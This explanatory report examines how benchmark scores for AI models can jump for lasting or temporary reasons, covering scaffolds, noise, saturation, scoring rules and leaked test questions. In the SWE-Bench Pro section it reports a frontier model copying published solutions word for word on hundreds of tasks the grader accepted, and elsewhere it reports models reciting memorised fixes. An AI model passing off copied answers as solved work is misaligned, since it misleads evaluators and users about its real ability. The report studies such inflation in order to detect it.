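# How to tell lasting gains in AI capability from temporary jumps in benchmark scores

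## What a benchmark score measures and why it can jump

AI developers and outside evaluators measure what AI models can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be 198 multiple-choice science questions or several hundred bugs to fix in real software. A new model often scores far above the one before it. Some of these jumps reflect lasting gains in ability, which also appear on new tasks, in other developers' models and in use outside the test. Others are temporary and disappear when evaluators change the tasks or the test conditions. Companies use these scores to choose models, and developers and governments use them to judge how soon AI might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Misreading a jump can therefore lead to needless alarm or a missed warning.

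Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Some laws define the term differently. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). That threshold no longer matches capability well. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than that amount.

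### From task to percentage

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes each step in producing a score. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The evaluator writes a prompt with an instruction, the question and four possible answers, and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. The evaluator then sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet through a company that hosts the model. A short program searches the reply for the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. The published score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several runs.

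In longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, a model has to read files, change them and run the result. A language model by itself only produces text, so software around it turns that text into commands and feeds the results back. This software, called a scaffold or harness, provides the model's tools, memory and prompts and sets the number of attempts. Automatic tests then check the repaired program, and the task counts as solved if they pass.

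Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. It includes the choice of scaffold, the wording of prompts and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. Published papers often leave these choices out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, only 21.2% disclose whether the reasoning was switched on.

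### The parts of a score

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as a sum:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise

A benchmark score can be treated as the sum of a model's ability, bias and noise. Bias pushes the score predictably up or down. Noise varies from one run to the next, and in this formula it grows as the benchmark gets worse at telling strong systems apart. The formula is a useful start, but it hides how many things can move a score. A score can jump because of the model's ability, elicitation, earlier exposure to the questions, weaknesses in the grader, chance, or the scale itself.

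A recent result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much elicitation can matter. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. Both the 62.7% and the 99.9% are sound. The standard scaffold allows a comparison between developers on equal terms, while the other shows what the model can do with its maker's tools. Part of any gap between the 99.9% and a rival's standard score would come from the difference in scaffolds.

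Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold usually affects scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly strong models. Their strongest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when only the scaffold changed, while six leading models under the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on a test of general-assistant tasks and found that a single model's score varied by up to 28 points. That gap is 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this.

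The best contrary evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired that programming benchmark and then ran three models under three scaffolds each. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues had said that such a result would count against their thesis. It does, but these models were already solving 84% to 98% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could add little. The effect of the scaffold also differs between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, and the estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where higher means closer agreement. The scaffold's effect on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

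Exposure to the questions or close copies of them in training data (contamination) can let a model answer from memory.

Benchmark graders can accept copied solutions and reject correct ones. Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In one set of runs with internet access, a frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that the grader marked as solved. With the source blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Other tasks had hidden tests that rejected correct work because they required details missing from the instructions. Correcting such errors can also make scores jump. Every system had failed the same 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were corrected, and after the correction all the frontier systems solved 15.

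Chance affects scores most on small benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model scored 73.3% on 15 customer-service tasks and 86.7% on an identical rerun, a difference of two tasks. Even on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Epoch AI saw one model's average score range from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings, and could not distinguish those differences from chance.

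The scale of a benchmark can also distort how large a gain looks. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, and so does a rise from 40% to 70%, though only the second looks like a leap. If most tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can carry a model past many of them at once, so steady progress shows up as a sudden jump. Lewis (2026) concludes in *General capability* that benchmark scores can usually show which model is better but rarely by how much. This is also a problem for Esposito and Zhang's sum, which treats score and true quality as if they shared a unit.

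### Construct validity

Suppose an accounting firm hires bookkeepers by exam. The exam has complete records, a time limit and one right answer to each question, while the job involves missing receipts, clients who change their minds, and mistakes that surface months later. A candidate who scores 90% will probably be a better bookkeeper than one who scores 50%, but not necessarily 1.8 times as good. A candidate who practiced on past exams for a month may have raised their score a lot without becoming much better at the job. The exam therefore has moderate construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

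The same gap exists for AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The score is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that word problems are a good sample of it. Their review of 445 benchmarks gives some reason to doubt how well scores reflect capabilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, about half offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nevertheless tend to report a score as if it were the capability.

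Lewis divides the problem into two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured, and from there to the thing people care about. More questions and better graders help only with the first step. Even a flawless exam in bookkeeping theory may not show how well someone can keep books.

### Five checks for a lasting gain

Since so many things can raise a score, the score alone cannot settle whether a gain will last. Five further observations can, between them:

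- The gain appears on new questions. If evaluators write fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty after a model's training has ended, memory of the old ones cannot explain a high score. A repeat also exposes luck.
- It appears on different tasks that need the same ability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others: Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. A large jump on one test with no movement on its neighbours is therefore unusual enough to need an explanation.
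- It appears in other developers' models. This makes one company's scaffold, or its training for one test, a less likely cause. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 97.5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published solutions are older than all of these models and every developer could have trained on them.
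- It appears in cheaper models later. An ability that spreads to smaller models no longer depends on exceptional spending. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2% of the same tasks, but only 52.9% of the 51 hardest, so the spread was well advanced for routine repairs and incomplete for difficult ones.
- It appears in work outside the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in a workplace depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Benchmarks leave most of this out.

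A jump can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a gain that holds on new questions but disappears on related tasks is real but narrow. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could improve on every new version of the exam and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

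The opposite error is to miss a gain because the best models' scores are already bunched near the benchmark's maximum, a condition called saturation. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash score within two points of each other on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They tie on 591 of the tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. Dan and colleagues picked those 51 partly because models had failed them, which may exaggerate the gap, but it barely shows in the overall percentages.

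### Leading and lagging indicators

Of the five checks, writing fresh questions may take weeks, whereas cheaper models and changes in real work can take much longer to appear. A company choosing a model loses little by waiting, but waiting is riskier for people who must prepare for dangerous capabilities. For them, the order in which the evidence arrives matters as much as its quality.

A leading indicator moves before the change of interest and a lagging indicator moves after it. Computing power is a leading indicator because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it an "ex ante proxy for capabilities" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Pretraining loss comes a little later. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities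 for pacing the frontier*, says it can forecast how strong a model will be at that point. It would not show a jump that came from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Adoption figures and records of harm are lagging indicators. Benchmarks fall in between, because a score for software repair comes after the training that produced the skill and, ideally, before the skill changes how programmers work.

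Early indicators give more time but weaker evidence. Safety policy needs the time because safeguards take time to build. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological weapons. A warning is useful only if its lead time, the interval between the warning and the arrival of the capability, is longer than the time needed to build the safeguards.

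The last of the five checks is unacceptable for a capability of this kind, because "work outside the test" would mean an attack. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as an uplift study, which compares how well novices do on a harmless simulation of the key steps with and without a model's help. Substitutes have their own problem of construct validity. Tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave in the real world, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of that report.

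Someone buying a product worries that a favourable setup has inflated the score, but someone watching for a dangerous capability has more to fear from a poor setup, which can hide an ability the model already has. For example, an evaluator who had tested GPT-6 Astra only at low effort with the standard scaffold would have recorded 17.5% for a model that could score 98%.

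## How ceilings and scoring rules distort progress

A benchmark's scale distorts measured progress even when every question is fair and no model has seen the answers. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, and many scoring rules give no credit for partly correct answers.

### The curve from ability to score

Exam designers usually describe the link between ability and success with a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

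Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, uses a record of who solved which task to estimate each test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty. It measures both on the same scale, so a test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Researchers also use IRT to place results from many benchmarks on one scale.

Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark are equally hard, and the best model starts two units of ability below that difficulty and gains one unit a year. The scores over seven years are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress sped up in the middle years and stalled at the end, although ability rose at the same rate throughout.

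Converting scores to odds (successes divided by failures) removes this distortion. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a rise from 88% to 95% represents about as much progress as a rise from 50% to 73%. The conversion works only if the tasks are about equally hard and guessing does not help. The table below adds two other benchmarks for the same five years of progress. One uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing gives a score of 25%. In the other, half the tasks are three units easier than in the original and half are three units harder.

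| Year | Equally hard tasks | Four-option questions | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 34% | 37% |
| 2 | 27% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 80% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 91% | 63% |

In the last column, progress looks slowest in the middle, when the model solves nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. A plateau at 50% can therefore come from a gap in difficulty between the easy and hard tasks.

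Tasks separate AI systems best when their difficulty is close to the systems' ability. If a system solves a task half the time, a small gain in ability adds about 13 times as many percentage points to its success rate as it would on a task the system solves 98% of the time. Esposito and Zhang include this effect in their model of how benchmarks age, in which only the hardest tasks still separate AI systems as they improve. They also assume that replacement tasks become ever more expensive, because few experts can write questions that hard, but the point about easy tasks does not depend on this assumption.

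### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 60 text benchmarks had lost their ability to distinguish the best models. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may start to distinguish models again if someone fixes it or a new kind of model arrives.

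Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in the scores. For a score s on a test with n questions, the calculation is:

- standard error of a score = √(s(1 − s) / n^0.5)
- standard error of the gap = √(first model's standard error² + fifth model's standard error²)
- R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the gap
- index = e^(−R²)

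An index near 1 means that the gap between the first and fifth scores is much smaller than its uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the first model scores 93% and the fifth 90%. The effective number of questions is 10,000^0.5, or 100. The 3-point gap then has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so R is about 0.76 and the index is about 0.56, which Akhtar and colleagues class as moderate saturation.

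Taking the square root greatly changes the result. With the usual formula, which counts all 10,000 questions, R would be 7.6 and the index practically zero, so the three-point gap would be beyond doubt. Akhtar and colleagues take the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate. When they checked the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band of the index. The ranking is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of formula than any count of saturated benchmarks.

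The index also leaves out half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stalled progress. If the top scores in the example were 43% and 40% instead of 93% and 90%, the index would be higher, at 0.83, because scores near the middle of the scale have larger standard errors.

With those reservations, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of these reached 0.9. Age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. That difference was not statistically significant, but age was still a predictor when the researchers modelled all the factors together. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because its formula gives larger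 tests smaller standard errors.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising for them. But older benchmarks would also saturate if models were becoming more capable, since better models solve more of the same tasks. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the first suggests temporary jumps and the second suggests lasting gains.

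Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, so age may explain part of the difference. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to saturation, and neither did keeping the test questions private. The finding on private tests is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Private questions may still serve their main purpose of keeping answers out of training data, but they cannot stop models from getting better at the task.

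### The dispute over emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how many apparent leaps it explains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

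Flat scores could also mislead experts about future progress. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural change they had proposed. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

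Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the scoring rule. If a task has L steps, the model must get every step right to earn a point and errors are independent, then:

chance of solving the whole task = (chance of getting one step right)^L

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
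|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, a large improvement, the score hardly moves, but it climbs from about 11% to 60% as accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. Small tests sharpen this contrast. A model with a 0.6% chance of solving each task will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 tasks, and so seem to lack the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the pattern resembles the published jumps.

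"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, result from the scoring rule. In GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, scoring the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, instead of by exact match, turned the sudden jumps into gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under exact match. The paper also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

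Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match might disguise gradual gains, but thought this explanation incomplete. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that partial credit can mislead too. If the right answer to a sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, changing one digit corrects it, yet it is off by 7,000. They also consider the threshold for emergence in part of the BIG-Bench review too high. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used, far below the cut-off of 100.

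The right scoring rule depends on the use. A program that is 95% correct may be useless, so a rise from 11% to 60% in completed tasks is a real gain, and the scoring rule doesn't make it temporary. But scoring only completed tasks makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. An evaluator who also scored the separate steps would have expected it.

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, questions on the periodic table, transcription from the phonetic alphabet and translation from French to English. The translation example is weak. It is scored with BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that small changes in error rate can produce large changes in BLEU scores.

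Berti and colleagues describe later experiments that provide better evidence. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them partly by the probability they gave to the correct answer. On two multiple-choice exams, performance stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then rose sharply. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. As model size increased, the amount memorised changed abruptly, even when measured by loss, which is continuous. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar change within single training runs. Of 34 models, all those with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

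Zhao and colleagues (2026), also cited in the survey, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size from different random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A developer that trains one very large model sees only one run, so an ability can seem to appear suddenly even if the chance of learning it rose gradually.

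Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Pooling models with different designs would blur jumps that happen at different model sizes, so this result does not rule out abrupt changes within a single family of models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes whether abilities emerge suddenly as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring rules account for many of the jumps reported in 2022, and that some abrupt changes during training are real.

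### Getting more from solved tasks

Once models solve every task, partial credit cannot distinguish them, but their transcripts, the records of their reasoning, messages and tool use, may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether those differences can predict how models will do on harder tasks.

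The researchers recreated saturation from past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They treated tasks that the three strongest references all solved as saturated, and used the rest to measure each model's ability with IRT. Another language model then read two correct solutions to the same saturated task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the reference models to convert these judgments into ability estimates for the new models.

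Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26, or a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability. A baseline without transcripts had a mean squared error of 1.37, or a typical error of about 1.2 units. That baseline is easy to beat because it gives every new model the average ability of the older ones, which amounts to predicting no progress. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been a harder test.

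The method worked best in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The gains in mathematics and science were not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem in practice because many developers do not release the full reasoning of their best models. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

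The judges did worst in early 2025, when reasoning models entered the sample and early warning would have been most valuable. They underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the logistic curve above, that is the difference between solving half the tasks and solving about nine in ten. The judges had only older kinds of model for comparison, and removing the reasoning text cut the squared error by only about half.

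The judges can also favour a solution for how it looks. In one example, they preferred a solution because it included an explicit derivation, and none of them noticed a mistake in it. The method also needs some harder tasks on which to measure the reference models, so it can keep a benchmark useful for longer but cannot replace new benchmarks.

### Saturation and lasting ability

Saturation is sometimes good evidence of a lasting gain. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a well-defined task, scores near the ceiling may mean models have mastered the task. The evidence is stronger if the high scores also hold on new questions and across several developers' models.

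Saturation is weak evidence about the pace of progress. In the worked example, the model gained as much ability between 95% and 98% as in any earlier year. Saturation also makes estimates of ability less certain. With 200 questions of equal difficulty, a score of 50% narrows ability to a range of about half a unit, while a score of 98% leaves a range of nearly two units, or almost two years of progress in the example.

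A near-perfect score sets a rough minimum for what a model can do on tasks of that kind, but no maximum. This is worrying for dangerous capabilities, because the model may be more capable than the test shows. A developer that needs to show that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack must therefore use tasks hard enough for the model to fail.

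## Leaked test questions and training for the test

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark in three ways. The training data may contain the exact questions. It may instead contain paraphrases of them or solutions posted online. Or the developer may train the model on other tasks of the same type, which is legitimate. All three raise the score, but the gains carry over to other tasks to very different degrees.

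### Copies, paraphrases and practice

A model that has memorised an answer gains only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest:

gain in score = share of answers memorised × failure rate without memory

A model that memorises a tenth of a test's answers gains 8 points if it could solve 20% of the test unaided, but only 2 if it could solve 80%. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. Reddy estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject.

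Gains also grow with the number of leaked copies. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, re-analysed an experiment in which researchers had added test questions to training data a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 and 256 copies by about 40. Such gains may not carry over to new questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that small models did better on a mathematics test after training on web text that contained copies of it, and attributes the improvement to memorisation.

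Training on paraphrased test questions can help a model answer questions it has never seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that restate a test question in different words or supply the key to solving it. They found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the contest site CodeForces.

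Researchers trained Olmo 3 on variants of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the practised and the unpractised half. It stayed at about 28% on a related test of detective puzzles, which suggests that the model had learned the patterns of MuSR without becoming a better reasoner. But 28% is barely above guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on variants of half the questions in MBPP, a programming test, raised accuracy by 9 points on the practised half and 7 on the other. Part of the gain carried over to another programming test, where the score rose from 55% to 67%.

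Keeping a test set private prevents its questions from being copied into training data, but a model can still learn the answers from other sources. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. A model that has read the reports may know the answers without having seen the test.

### Four ways to detect a leak

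The oldest method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test questions. A program splits each question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the data. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words. This method finds copies but misses nearly all paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the 13-word rule to the duplicates they had found, it caught 6.1% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% for MBPP. All the published filters and standard methods they tried on each benchmark caught a combined 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

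Comparing training and test data by meaning as well as wording is practical for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items this way. The same comparison is much harder with the trillions of words used to train a frontier model, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation by comparing a model's answers with the published solutions. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs, measures how many 12-token sequences in a model's code also appear in the original program. Among the models tested, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs of memorisation. This method misses a model that remembers the idea behind a solution and writes its own version.

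A second method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word. An evaluator can use them to calculate the probability of a question's exact wording. An unusually high value suggests that the text was in the training data. However, ordinary phrases are probable whether or not they were in the training data, and training on a paraphrase does little to raise the probability of the original wording. Zhang and Stadie cite evidence that such tests do little better than chance on the vast datasets used in pretraining.

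The third method compares scores on questions published before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates. A DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o's score fell on problems published from November 2023, its official cutoff. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly level.

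A decline after the cutoff does not prove a leak. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's cutoff, so no answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because they knew more about the period just before their cutoff. There can also be a leak when the score stays level across the cutoff.

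A sudden drop in scores at a model's training cutoff is better evidence of leaked questions, because general knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie looked for such drops in the LiveCodeBench results, using newer models to adjust for changes in question difficulty. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's score dropped 9.0 points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested.

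The fourth method is to write a new test that matches the old one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems described earlier. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that took a similar number of steps and had answers of similar size. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

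Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

Memorised questions explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the worst-affected models did not assign the wording an especially high probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped.

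An easier version of this method changes the numbers in existing questions. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the change increased logical errors on GSM8K by 6 points for the small model Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o. Two other small models made fewer errors, which suggests that differences of a few points can arise without a leak.

Parallel tests can miss gains that are limited to one kind of task. In the MuSR experiment, practice on variants raised scores on unseen questions as much as on practised ones, so a new set of MuSR questions would have shown no gap. To find such gains, evaluators have to test the same ability with a different kind of task.

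### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

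OpenAI's engineers reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that required a function name missing from the instructions. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362, which o3 could solve reliably. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that practical ceiling.

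One sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions left out, along with the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes, and Gemini recited one fix when given only the problem's ID.

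OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it. Its examples prove that models were exposed, but OpenAI does not publish how many problems each model could recall or how many points this added to its score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect of leakage on scores by disguising the code. They reworded the instructions, renamed files and functions, and rearranged and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, with GPT-5.1 falling from 44.6% to 36.2%. The largest drop was on 300 problems chosen for showing the strongest signs of leakage.

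Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself made problems harder by applying it to 110 problems created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.3%, which supports their explanation, but 19 solved problems are too few to rule out an effect of several points. Renaming caused most of the drop on the old problems, while rewording the instructions had almost no effect. Part of the lost advantage may therefore have been general familiarity with popular software, which is also useful to a working programmer.

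Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the problems for signs of memorisation and left out the suspect ones when reporting results for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding that it had fewer and milder leaks. SWE-bench Pro also had faults, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or retired most of its tasks.

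### Practice on the same type of task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies how much training for the test distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 models that had completed only the first stage of training, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

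The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared. This suggests that the newer models had already been trained on more data of this kind.

A further experiment makes leaked questions an unlikely cause. On two other benchmarks, where models chose the most probable ending to a text, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject.

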